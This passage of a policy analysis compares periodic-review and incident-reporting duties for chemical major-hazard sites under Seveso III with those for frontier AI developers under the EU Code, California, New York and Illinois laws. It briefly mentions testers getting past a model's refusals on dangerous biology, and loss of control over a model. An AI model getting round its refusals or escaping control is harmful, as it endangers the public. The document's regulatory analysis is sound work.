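Ireland gives its authority, the HSA, much more control over modifications than the Directive requires. The operator must submit its updated documents early enough for the HSA to examine them. The HSA replies within four weeks of receiving the appropriate documents, and can permit the modification, require further safeguards, reject the modification or refer it to the local planning authority.

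The choice depends on the remaining risk, judged against the limits from the Irish significance test. HSA permits a modification if the risks are broadly acceptable or the operator has shown that they are as low as reasonably practicable. An operator could also go ahead with a change that cuts a worker's annual risk of death from 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The lower figure is still twice the upper limit, but the exception for changes that reduce an existing risk applies, because refusing would keep the worker in greater danger.

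If the main problem is the risk outside the site and the operator has no reasonable way to reduce it enough, HSA refers the modification to the planning authority and provides technical advice. It does the same if the necessary safeguards are outside the operator's control. In the example of the tank near the site boundary, the new liquid would create a risk of 9.35 in 1,000,000 a year beyond the fence, against a normal limit of 1 in 1,000,000. Unless the company could bring the risk below the limit, planners would have to consider the change.

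If the planning authority decides that putting a different liquid into an existing tank is not "development" and needs no planning permission, the modification goes back to HSA, which can still insist on safeguards. Without this rule, a change that required no building work could go ahead without either authority checking it.

In practice, Ireland has a system of prior consent, although no single provision requires every operator to wait for approval. The explicit prohibitions apply once the HSA has told the operator that it must install further safeguards first or that the change is going to the planners. But the operator must leave the HSA enough time to decide, and starting work before the four weeks are up would defeat the purpose of that requirement.

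In Britain, *Review of safety reports* requires the operator to send its revisions before making the modification but does not require it to wait for an answer. If HSE needed six months to examine the new chapters on a tank, the operator could have built and filled the tank by then. Other laws, such as planning rules, may still require permission. Inspectors can also intervene if they find a serious danger, but asking for a different location is harder once the tank exists.

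Prior consent has disadvantages too. It delays useful changes, including safety improvements, and an operator might start to treat the authority's permission as proof that its design is safe. HSA can also only assess the modifications that operators report. The managers at Flixborough saw the temporary pipe as routine plumbing, so they might never have asked for permission.

| | Britain | Ireland |
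|---|---|---|
| Guide to the changes | Narrative text recommended | Change log expected |
| Time to examine a five-year revision | 4 months, or 6 for larger changes | 4 months, plus 2 after any further information |
| Before a significant modification | Send revisions in advance | Send updates in advance and allow time for a decision |
| Authority's answer on a modification | No separate time limit in the review rule | Within 4 weeks |
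| Charge | Hourly rate for time spent | €1,800 to €6,000 for a significant modification |
| If a report is inadequate | Further action and inspection, then enforcement if necessary | One opportunity to add information, then rejection |

In France, the prefect receives a review notice every five years even if the safety report hasn't changed, so inspectors always have the operator's reasoning to examine. The authorities can then order a revision or impose new requirements. In Britain, inspectors may have only a sentence confirming that a review took place.

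### Who pays for the examination

British and Irish operators pay for much of this work. HSE explains that the people who create major-accident risks, rather than taxpayers, should bear the cost of controlling them. It charges an hourly rate, set each year, for the time inspectors spend on a site. This includes assessing the report, examining additional information, visiting the site and holding the pre-receipt meeting for a revision. The operator also pays for any outside expert the authority needs.

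When the authority charges by the hour, an operator pays less for a clear report because inspectors need less time to understand it. Operators of badly run sites pay more because they get more visits. But an operator that openly reports many changes may also pay more than one that reports few. The authority can reduce this problem by looking for unreported changes during inspections, though operators may still feel that reporting openly costs them money.

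In Ireland, HSA charges between €1,800 and €6,000 to assess a significant modification. The minimum covers the first three days, which is €600 a day. If HSA charges the same rate for further days, an operator reaches the maximum after ten days. The cap makes the cost predictable, and €6,000 is small compared with the price of most industrial projects. The charge could matter more to a small company that only wants to rearrange a warehouse. Such a company might be tempted to log the change as minor, because a log entry has no assessment charge.

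British operators can also dispute a bill. A panel can decide whether the work was chargeable, whether the authority followed its own procedures and whether the costs were reasonable.

### Prohibiting a site from operating

The strongest sanction is to close all or part of a site. Article 19 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires governments to do this if the operator's measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are "seriously deficient". Failing to carry out necessary actions from an inspection report can count as evidence of this. Governments can also choose to prohibit operation if the operator has not submitted required documents on time. The operator must be able to appeal in both cases.

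A plant can be safe even if its safety report is poor. The Health and Safety Authority warns its inspectors not to confuse a serious deficiency in the report with one in the safety measures, which they have to assess during an inspection. Suppose an operator has excellent fire protection but uses the wrong model to calculate how far a fire would spread. Inspectors could reject the report without closing the site. But a convincing report would not protect an operator whose overfill switches did not work. Closing a site also has costs, and shutting down a complex process can itself be risky, so it makes sense to look at the plant before deciding.

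The rule is stricter for new sites. An Irish operator can't start construction or operation, or increase its stocks to upper-tier quantities, until the authority is satisfied with the safety report and has given permission. Operators that have not yet opened have a strong reason to produce a good report, because they have more to lose from a slow reply than those already running.

The optional power to close a site over late documents does not fit a missed review very well. The Directive gives operators five years to carry out the review but only requires them to send any updates "without delay". If nothing needs updating, there may be no document to send, so an operator that skipped its review could argue that it had not missed a submission deadline. The authority could still request a review if new facts or knowledge justified one. British inspectors are in a better position because operators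 must also confirm reviews that changed nothing. If more than five years have passed since the last full report or confirmation, the inspector has good reason to ask what happened.

Authorities usually start with something less drastic. The *Performance Report 2016/17* of the COMAH Strategic Forum, a group of British regulators and industry representatives, counted 1,236 "regulatory actions" in the year to March 2017, when Britain had 884 COMAH sites. These actions require operators to fix a problem by a set date, and inspectors use them when a formal enforcement notice is not justified. If the problem is more serious or the operator does not cooperate, the authority can issue a notice or prosecute. The total includes every kind of major-hazard problem, from ageing pipes to emergency planning, and the forum did not count late or inadequate reviews separately.

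Prohibitions are rare. According to the European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), nine member states prohibited the operation of 67 establishments, 0.6% of the total, between 2019 and 2022 because of seriously deficient measures. The other 18 countries reported none. They may have had safer sites, solved problems earlier by other means, or been more reluctant to close a business. The figures do not show which explanation is right, or how many sites, if any, were closed over late documents.

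### No count of overdue reviews

The Commission's report for 2019 to 2022 has figures on inspections, emergency plans, public information and accidents, but none on how many safety reports operators had reviewed on time. That number would probably be the first thing to check when judging whether the review rule works.

The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017), which covers 2012 to 2014, explains why the Commission had dropped safety reports from its questionnaire. Earlier assessments had found no systematic shortcomings in how operators prepared them, and the Commission wanted to concentrate on known problems. That is reasonable for a while, but an old finding becomes weaker each year, and preparing a report is different from keeping it correct. In the same report, the Commission concluded that operators were largely complying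 with the requirements for safety reports, even though it had not asked the member states about them for that period.

About 65% of upper-tier establishments were inspected at least once a year in 2019 to 2022, down from 69% in the previous period. For the rest, authorities set the frequency according to the hazards and the operator's record, as the Directive allows and as Britain also does. A site without an annual visit has therefore not necessarily been neglected. Several countries blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for less frequent inspections. The share of lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years rose from 65% to 86%.

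Fewer visits to upper-tier sites give inspectors fewer opportunities to compare safety reports with conditions on site. But the European Commission did not report how often inspectors made that comparison, and one careful visit may be more useful than three brief ones.

External emergency plans are a better example of how a fixed interval can fail. Public authorities must review and test these plans at least every three years. In 2022, 96% of upper-tier sites had a plan or an exemption, but authorities had not tested 21% of the plans in more than three years. The pandemic was the usual explanation, and some countries also mentioned a lack of staff or money. Others had not received the information they needed for the plans. Some of that information should come from the operators' safety reports, although the Commission did not specify who had failed to provide it.

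So even public authorities missed a clear legal deadline for about one plan in five. Operators may be more punctual with their safety reports, because a regulator can take action against them, but confirming this would require a count of how many reports are on time.

British evaluations do not fill the gap. HSE's *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999* estimated the costs and benefits of the Regulations as a whole, but was not designed to explain why some operators performed well and others badly. The best British evidence on reviews is still Beals's 2004 finding that operators had sent in far fewer revised reports than the authority expected.

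### What the accident figures can show

The Commission credits the Directive with helping to keep major accidents rare. It reported about 22 a year for 2019 to 2022, compared with an average of fewer than 30 a year for 2005 to 2022, which at first sight looks like a considerable improvement.

However, the figure of 22 a year includes near misses. The accident database had 87 events for the four years, or just under 22 a year. Only 62 of them were major accidents, or 15.5 a year, while 24 were near misses and one was another type of event.

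The correct figure makes the fall look even larger, but the data for the latest years are incomplete. The published data include 16 major accidents in 2019, 16 in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only 6 in 2022. Many reports for 2022 had probably not yet appeared, since a fourfold improvement in the safety of Europe's chemical plants in one year is unlikely. The European Commission acknowledges in a footnote to the headline figure that the published data are partial.

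The casualty figures are also uncertain. The report's text gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries for the four years, while the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24 deaths and 96 injuries. The chart may cover only major accidents and the text all events, but the report does not explain the difference.

Even complete figures would vary a lot by chance. If accidents happened independently at an average rate of 16 a year, the standard deviation would be √16, or 4. Most years would have between 8 and 24 accidents even if safety did not change. If better reviews prevented one accident in ten, the average would fall by only 1.6 a year, and it would take decades to distinguish this from ordinary variation.

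The review rule is also just one of many things that could have reduced accidents. Over the same decades, Europe changed its inspection rules and emergency planning, companies bought more reliable equipment, and the United Kingdom, which had the fourth-largest number of sites in the EU, left the bloc. Every upper-tier operator has to review its safety report, so there is no comparable group without that duty.

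Comparing upper-tier with lower-tier sites does not solve this. Between 2000 and 2014, about 70% of major accidents happened at upper-tier sites, although these make up less than half of all establishments. But upper-tier sites need safety reports because they hold larger quantities of dangerous substances, so their higher share of accidents does not show that the reports cause accidents.

The European Commission was more cautious in its 2017 report, noting that the number of accidents was not meaningful on its own and that there were too few comparable accidents to draw sound conclusions. It is even harder to draw conclusions from accident numbers about a single duty within the Directive.

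Investigators could learn more by asking after every accident whether the safety report covered that kind of accident, when the operator had last reviewed the report, and whether anything had changed since then that should have led to another review. If many accidents involved a change or a warning that the operator had not considered, the case for better review triggers would be strong. If most involved hazards that the operator had described correctly but failed to control, more frequent reviews would probably achieve little, and inspectors would do better to spend the time on site.

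Authorities could also publish how many reviews fell due each year, how many operators completed them on time and how many reviews led to a revision. A high revision rate could mean that operators review carefully, or that they let their reports get badly out of date between reviews. To tell the difference, the authority would need to know why operators made the revisions, which is another reason to ask them to explain their changes. Member states will next report to the Commission in 2027, on the years 2023 to 2026, in a format that focuses on standardised numbers. Those numbers would be most useful here if they counted all reviews, including those that led to no change.

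## Review duties that frontier AI developers already have

Frontier AI developers already have to review their safety documents, usually at much shorter intervals than five years. In the EU, a voluntary code describes how they can do this to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. California has had a binding law since January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the rest of Illinois's takes effect a year later. The AI documents do not correspond exactly to the chemical safety documents under Seveso III, so comparing the rules requires some care.

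### Which document matches which

A safety framework most resembles the major-accident prevention policy (MAPP) and the safety management system. The developer uses it to explain how it assesses risks, when it considers them acceptable, who is responsible and how it will keep the framework up to date. A model report is closer to the safety report. In it, the developer describes one model, gives its test results, lists the safeguards and their limits, and justifies its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the two documents with ones that companies wrote before the Code, namely their safety policies and the model cards they publish with new models.

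A framework review is therefore best compared with the review of the MAPP. Article 8 of Seveso III requires operators to review the MAPP at least every five years, the same interval as for the safety report, and to update it where necessary. A developer that reviews its framework every year does so five times as often as the Directive requires of operators.

AI frameworks differ from MAPPs in several ways. An Irish chemical operator has to compare its risks with limits that the Health and Safety Authority has published, while an AI developer writes its own limits into its framework. The developer can change the standard that its models have to meet by revising the framework, but a chemical operator cannot change its limits by rewriting its MAPP. Framework reviews therefore deserve more outside attention than MAPP reviews usually get.

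A chemical site also has a fixed location and known neighbours, which is why planners and emergency services can use its safety report. They cannot use a model report in the same way, because a model can run in many data centres and in thousands of other companies' products.

The operator of a new chemical site has to send its safety report before construction or operation begins, but an AI developer doesn't have to send its model report until it puts the model on the market. The model can already be dangerous before then, during training or while the company's own staff are using it.

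### Yearly framework assessments under the EU Code

The most detailed review rules for AI are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. It applies to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the AI Act's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). This threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act*.

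The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Even so, there would probably be far fewer developers than chemical sites with a safety report.

Under Measure 1.3, the developer has to carry out a *framework assessment* every 12 months, counting from when it placed the model on the market. This corresponds to a review in the chemical rules. It must do the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it, or will do so. The Code gives three examples:

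- the developer is going to change how it develops models, and this could foreseeably make the risks of at least one model unacceptable;
- serious incidents or near misses with its own or similar models suggest that the risks are not acceptable;
- the risks of a model have changed materially, for example because a safeguard has become less effective.

The developer has to assess whether its framework is good enough and whether it has followed it. In judging whether the framework is good enough, it must take into account how it expects to develop and sell models over the next 12 months, whereas a Seveso review mainly concerns the present. It must also identify each time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, and the reasons. If it might fail again, it needs a plan to put things right.

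The deadline for the next assessment can be unclear. Suppose a company puts one model on the market in March and another in September. Because the Code refers to "the model", it is unclear whether the September launch starts a second 12-month period. The Code also does not specify whether an early assessment in June moves the next deadline to the following June. British chemical operators were similarly unsure until the authority explained that a review of the whole report restarted the five-year period. An AI developer that wants to be sure of meeting the deadline can use the earliest date.

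If the assessment leads to an update, the developer must add a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. It then has five business days to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the full text. Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates, so if the developer finds nothing to change, it has no new document to provide, and the AI Office cannot tell from its files whether the assessment took place.

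Britain closed this gap for chemical sites by requiring a written confirmation. The AI Office can partly make up for it by asking developers for the records of important decisions that they must keep and show on request.

### Conditions written in advance

For model reports, the European Commission's chapter adds a useful step that Seveso III lacks. When the developer explains why a model's risks are acceptable, it must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this explanation. If one of these conditions later occurs, the developer has a reason to update the report.

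For example, a developer might consider a model acceptable because it reliably refuses to help with dangerous biology. The developer could then write that this explanation would fail if testers got past the refusals in more than 1% of attempts. If testers later succeed in 4% of attempts, the developer can't easily argue that the finding is irrelevant. Similarly, a fuel depot's operator could state in its safety report that it will review the report if any overfill switch fails a test. The developer loses this advantage if it writes only vague conditions, such as "a major change in the risk".

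Four other kinds of events can require an update:

- the model's abilities or tendencies change materially, for example because the developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or lets it use more computing power for each task;
- people use the model, or build it into other products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or near miss;
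- new evidence shows that the earlier tests were unreliable, or much better test methods become available.

The incident trigger is wider than the Seveso accident trigger because it also covers incidents involving similar models. Under Seveso, accidents at other sites fall under the knowledge trigger.

However, the Code lists all these events as examples of possible grounds. The duty applies only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Unlike a chemical operator after a major accident, an AI developer could decide that an incident did not affect its justification and leave the report unchanged.

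If the developer plans to give users an altered model and the change requires an update, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The Code follows the same order here as Article 11 of Seveso III. For other updates, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time".

### The six-month rule and its exceptions

A developer should also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. A model that stayed in this group and kept changing would require about ten updated reports over five years, compared with one compulsory periodic review for a chemical site.

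In practice the number will often be lower, because the developer can skip the update in any of three cases:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools or resources have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a suitable reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

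The first exception is the most questionable. A chemical operator has to review its report even if the plant has not changed, and a model can also become more dangerous without changing. People may find a new way around its refusals or learn to combine it with other software. The Code includes triggers for such events, but they depend on someone at the company noticing, and a fixed interval is supposed to reduce that dependence.

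Similarly, once a developer has enough better models on the market, an older one no longer needs six-monthly updates, even if it still has millions of users. The yearly framework assessment offers some protection because it must take account of the risks from all the developer's models. But it concerns the framework, so the developer might not recheck the evidence for each old model.

The second exception avoids wasted work. If an update is due on 1 September and the developer plans to launch a better model on 20 September, it makes sense to spend the time on the new model's report. But launches often slip. If the developer postponed the launch to November, the exception would presumably no longer apply, but the Code does not specify when the developer would then have to deliver the update.

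### What the AI Office receives, and when

A developer must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must give the AI Office the model report by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later. In that case, the developer must promptly provide an interim report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes any important changes in the wider risk landscape.

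People could therefore be using a new model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the complete evidence.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which depend on the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
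| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days after that. Article 16 of Seveso III requires a chemical operator to inform the authority of a major accident "as soon as practicable", but sets no number of days.

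Ten days may be a reasonable deadline for reporting a death, because it may take an investigation to establish that a chatbot contributed to it, whereas a fire at a chemical plant is obvious to everyone nearby. The Code partly addresses this difficulty by also requiring a report if the developer suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood", even without proof.

### How a voluntary Code affects a binding law

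Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act applies to companies either way. *Article 55* of the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The 12-month and six-month intervals come from the Code, not from Article 55.

Until a European technical standard replaces it, a company can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that follows neither the Code nor such a standard has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it should explain how those methods comply with the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. Reviewing its model reports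 every two years would not automatically break the law, but the company would have to explain why that was enough.

The Code is voluntary, but it affects how the Commission enforces the Act. The Commission will focus on checking whether companies that follow the Code keep their commitments, and it must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but would still have its duties under the Act.

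The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). Under the same article, it can also ask for new safeguards if its evaluation of the model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU.

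A provider that ignores such a request can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

These powers are substantial, but the Commission has more discretion over whether to use them than a chemical regulator has. Article 19 of Seveso III requires governments to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient, whereas under Article 93 of the AI Act the Commission "may" act where it considers this necessary and appropriate. In ordinary cases, the developer decides whether to go ahead, and it commits under the Code to do so only if it has found the risks acceptable.

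The AI Office will review the Code itself at least every two years, but any changes go to the signatories, who then decide whether to sign the new version. A developer could therefore keep following the old version while the AI Office considers it out of date. It is unclear how much that developer would still benefit from having signed.

### California's annual review

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is binding. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the review duties, set out in section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*, apply only to *large frontier developers*, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

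A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The public therefore gets both the text and the reasons, whereas the Seveso Directive only requires safety reports to be available to the public on request. But the developer can change the framework before it publishes the explanation, and if a review leads to no changes, it does not have to publish confirmation that the review took place.

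The law requires the developer to describe in its framework how it will revisit and update the framework, including "any criteria that trigger updates", but it does not list events that require an extra review. The word "any" seems to allow a developer to have no such criteria beyond the annual review. This section does not require the developer to review its framework even after a serious incident, although the framework must cover how the developer responds to incidents.

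A developer must also publish a *transparency report* before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This is much less than the EU Code requires in a full model report. The developer can also publish the report at the same moment as the model, which is too late for outsiders to influence the release.

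"Substantially modified" is as vague as "significant" in Seveso III. Ireland's chemical regulator dealt with a similar problem by publishing one test for all operators, but California's law leaves it to each large developer to explain in its framework how it will decide what counts. Two companies could therefore make the same change to their models, and only one might have to publish a new report. Outsiders can still read each company's test and judge whether the company has followed it.

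A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, so a voluntary promise in the framework can become a legal duty. For example, a company that promises in its framework to repeat its biological risk tests every six months must do so for as long as the promise remains there. It can delete the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and the law sets no minimum standard for those reasons.

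Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. The public does not receive these summaries. They are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and informs the Office in writing. They cover part of the period before release that a model report may miss.

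Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same Office within 15 days, or inform a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. BillTrack50 puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law at $1 million. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest ones. The law's section on frameworks and reports gives the Office no power to approve a model or stop its release.

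### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027. The amended Act follows the same basic template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its rules on reviewing and publishing frameworks are probably very similar. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred.

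Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini. A large company will therefore have to report incidents in Illinois before the state requires it to have a framework. The delay should make little difference to companies that already publish a framework in California.

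The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed before the bill became law has the same annual review as California's law and the same 30-day deadline for publishing material changes. Its rule on internal use is slightly different. A developer could still propose its own schedule for sending risk summaries, but the wording suggests that the state emergency agency would have to agree to at least part of the arrangement.

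Developers must report critical incidents to the emergency agency and the state Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the signed law kept these deadlines. In the senate's version, the 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe a critical incident has happened. The developer can add to its first report later.

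The same version would prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois from 2027 unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a fee. The statement resembles the notification that chemical operators send to the authority. The state would learn from it who is responsible, but filing it would not amount to getting permission for a particular model.

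### The audit in Illinois

Illinois's annual independent audit has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Of the requirements in these state laws, the audit is the most similar to the examination of a chemical safety report.

In the Senate's version, the auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the results. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

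The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any important failures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.

The annual framework review is a legal duty, so an auditor should be able to find out whether it really happened. That would deal with the problem of reviews that change nothing. An auditor could also notice if a company had not run the six-monthly tests it promised in its framework.

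The audit is still narrower than an inspector's assessment of a chemical safety report. An Irish inspector can reject a report because the operator has not shown that the risks are low enough. The Illinois auditor checks compliance, and the law lets each developer set its own risk thresholds, so a company with lenient thresholds could follow them and get a good audit. An AI developer can also choose its auditor, while a chemical operator cannot choose its inspector. The rules on financial interests reduce this conflict of interest, but an auditor may still hope that the company will hire it again the next year.

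Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### What the companies have promised

The largest developers also commit to reviews in their own policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in late 2025, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (22 September 2025).

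OpenAI promised in version 2 of its framework to review it at least once a year. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the details may change. Google DeepMind also promised, in version 3.0 of its own framework, to review it at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework or the company's adherence to it has been materially undermined. The test for an earlier review is almost the same as the one in the EU Code, which Google has signed.

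Anthropic has taken a different approach since 24 February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's list has version 2.2, of 14 May 2025. Under the new version, the company publishes *risk reports* every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it considers its models and how its safeguards reduce the risks. A risk report can cover several models, so it falls somewhere between a safety framework and a model report.

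Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the commitment no longer applies if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Reviews have become more regular, but a bad result is less certain to lead to a pause. At a chemical site, the authority can order the operator to stop even if the operator has changed its own policy.

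These policies are not always the documents the laws refer to. For example, Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. A promise made only in a company's general policy may therefore be harder to enforce in California than one made in the document it publishes to comply with SB 53.

### Frequent reviews with less examination

The AI rules require more frequent reviews than Seveso III does. They also set precise deadlines for reporting incidents, and the three state laws require companies to publish their frameworks without being asked. But the EU Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

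The biggest weakness is that neither the Code nor California law guarantees developers a timely official assessment of the documents they submit or publish. A chemical regulator must give the operator its conclusions on the safety report. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office their documents but sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond. California law does not require any authority to assess whether a framework is adequate. A developer could review its framework every year for five years without an official telling it whether the framework was adequate, while the operator of a fuel depot would normally get an answer to its one revised report within months.

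The AI Office may choose to examine the documents closely, and with so few companies it could do so in more depth than a chemical regulator. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to have 100 staff, which would be about 7 to 20 people per company if there are 5 to 15 developers. But a large staff would not give the AI Office the opportunity Ireland's authority has to decide on a significant modification before the operator makes it.

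Seveso III does not generally require prior consent for modifications either, but new upper-tier sites have to wait for the authority's conclusions. None of the AI rules requires a similar wait for a new model, though a new model is probably the closest equivalent to a new site.

| Rule and status | Periodic review | Planned changes | Incidents | Notice to an authority | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
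| Seveso III (binding through national law) | Safety report and MAPP at least every 5 years | Review before a significant modification | Report as soon as practicable; review after every major accident on site | Updated safety report without delay; authority gives its conclusions | Authority must prohibit operation if measures are seriously deficient |
| EU Code (voluntary, supports the binding AI Act) | Framework every 12 months; reports on the most capable models every 6 months, with exceptions | Update before release if the change materially undermines the justification | First report in 2 to 15 days; can require an update | Full documents to the AI Office, usually within 5 business days of an update | Commission may ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act |
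| California SB 53 (binding) | Framework at least once a year | Report by release of a new or substantially modified model; framework changes published within 30 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Internal-use summaries, normally every 3 months | No approval step; fines |
| New York RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | Probably once a year, as in California | Probably as in California | 72 hours | Incident reports to the state | No known approval step; fines |
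| Illinois SB 315 (binding, in stages from 2027) | Framework at least once a year and annual audit, both from 2028 | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Internal-use summaries; redacted audit report | No approval of individual models; fines |
| Company policies (voluntary) | Once a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; risk reports every 3 to 6 months at Anthropic | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy and the laws above | The company decides |

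## How often a frontier AI plan needs periodic review

Developers that follow the EU Code assess their safety frameworks every 12 months and update some model reports every six, so a five-year interval would be a large step backwards for them. The reasons five years can suit a chemical site still help show whether six or twelve months is short enough for AI. Five years is reasonable if the plant changes slowly, the operator already knows most of the hazards, and large changes trigger a separate review. These conditions do not always hold at chemical sites, as Buncefield and the valve at Stoker's terminal show, and they hold much less well at AI companies.

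### How much can change between reviews

A petrol tank works in much the same way after five years, but the best AI models can do far more than those of five years earlier. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed one measure of this change, the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks on which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this figure for leading models, using over a hundred software tasks.

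If the time horizon doubles every d months and the developer reviews its plan every T months, the growth between two reviews is

growth = 2^(T/d)

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 doublings, about 32,800-fold | 8.6 doublings, about 380-fold |
| 1 year | 3 doublings, 8-fold | 1.7 doublings, about 3.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.5 doublings, about 2.8-fold | 0.9 doublings, about 1.8-fold |

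In spring 2026 the strongest model on METR's chart had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. If that doubled every four months, it would reach 128 hours after one year, a little over three working weeks. After five years it would be more than 260 years of full-time work, and nobody could design a test with tasks that long. This calculation illustrates how long a five-year interval is and is not a forecast.

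The doubling times are uncertain. METR's earlier estimate was seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but in March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. That estimate uses METR's measure, so it is not fully independent evidence.

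The trend may also slow. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning* takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results.

The measure also has limits. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. When a model completes nearly every task, the results give little information about where the curve should fall, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A longer time horizon in software also does not mean that a model is proportionally more dangerous in biology, or dangerous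 at all.

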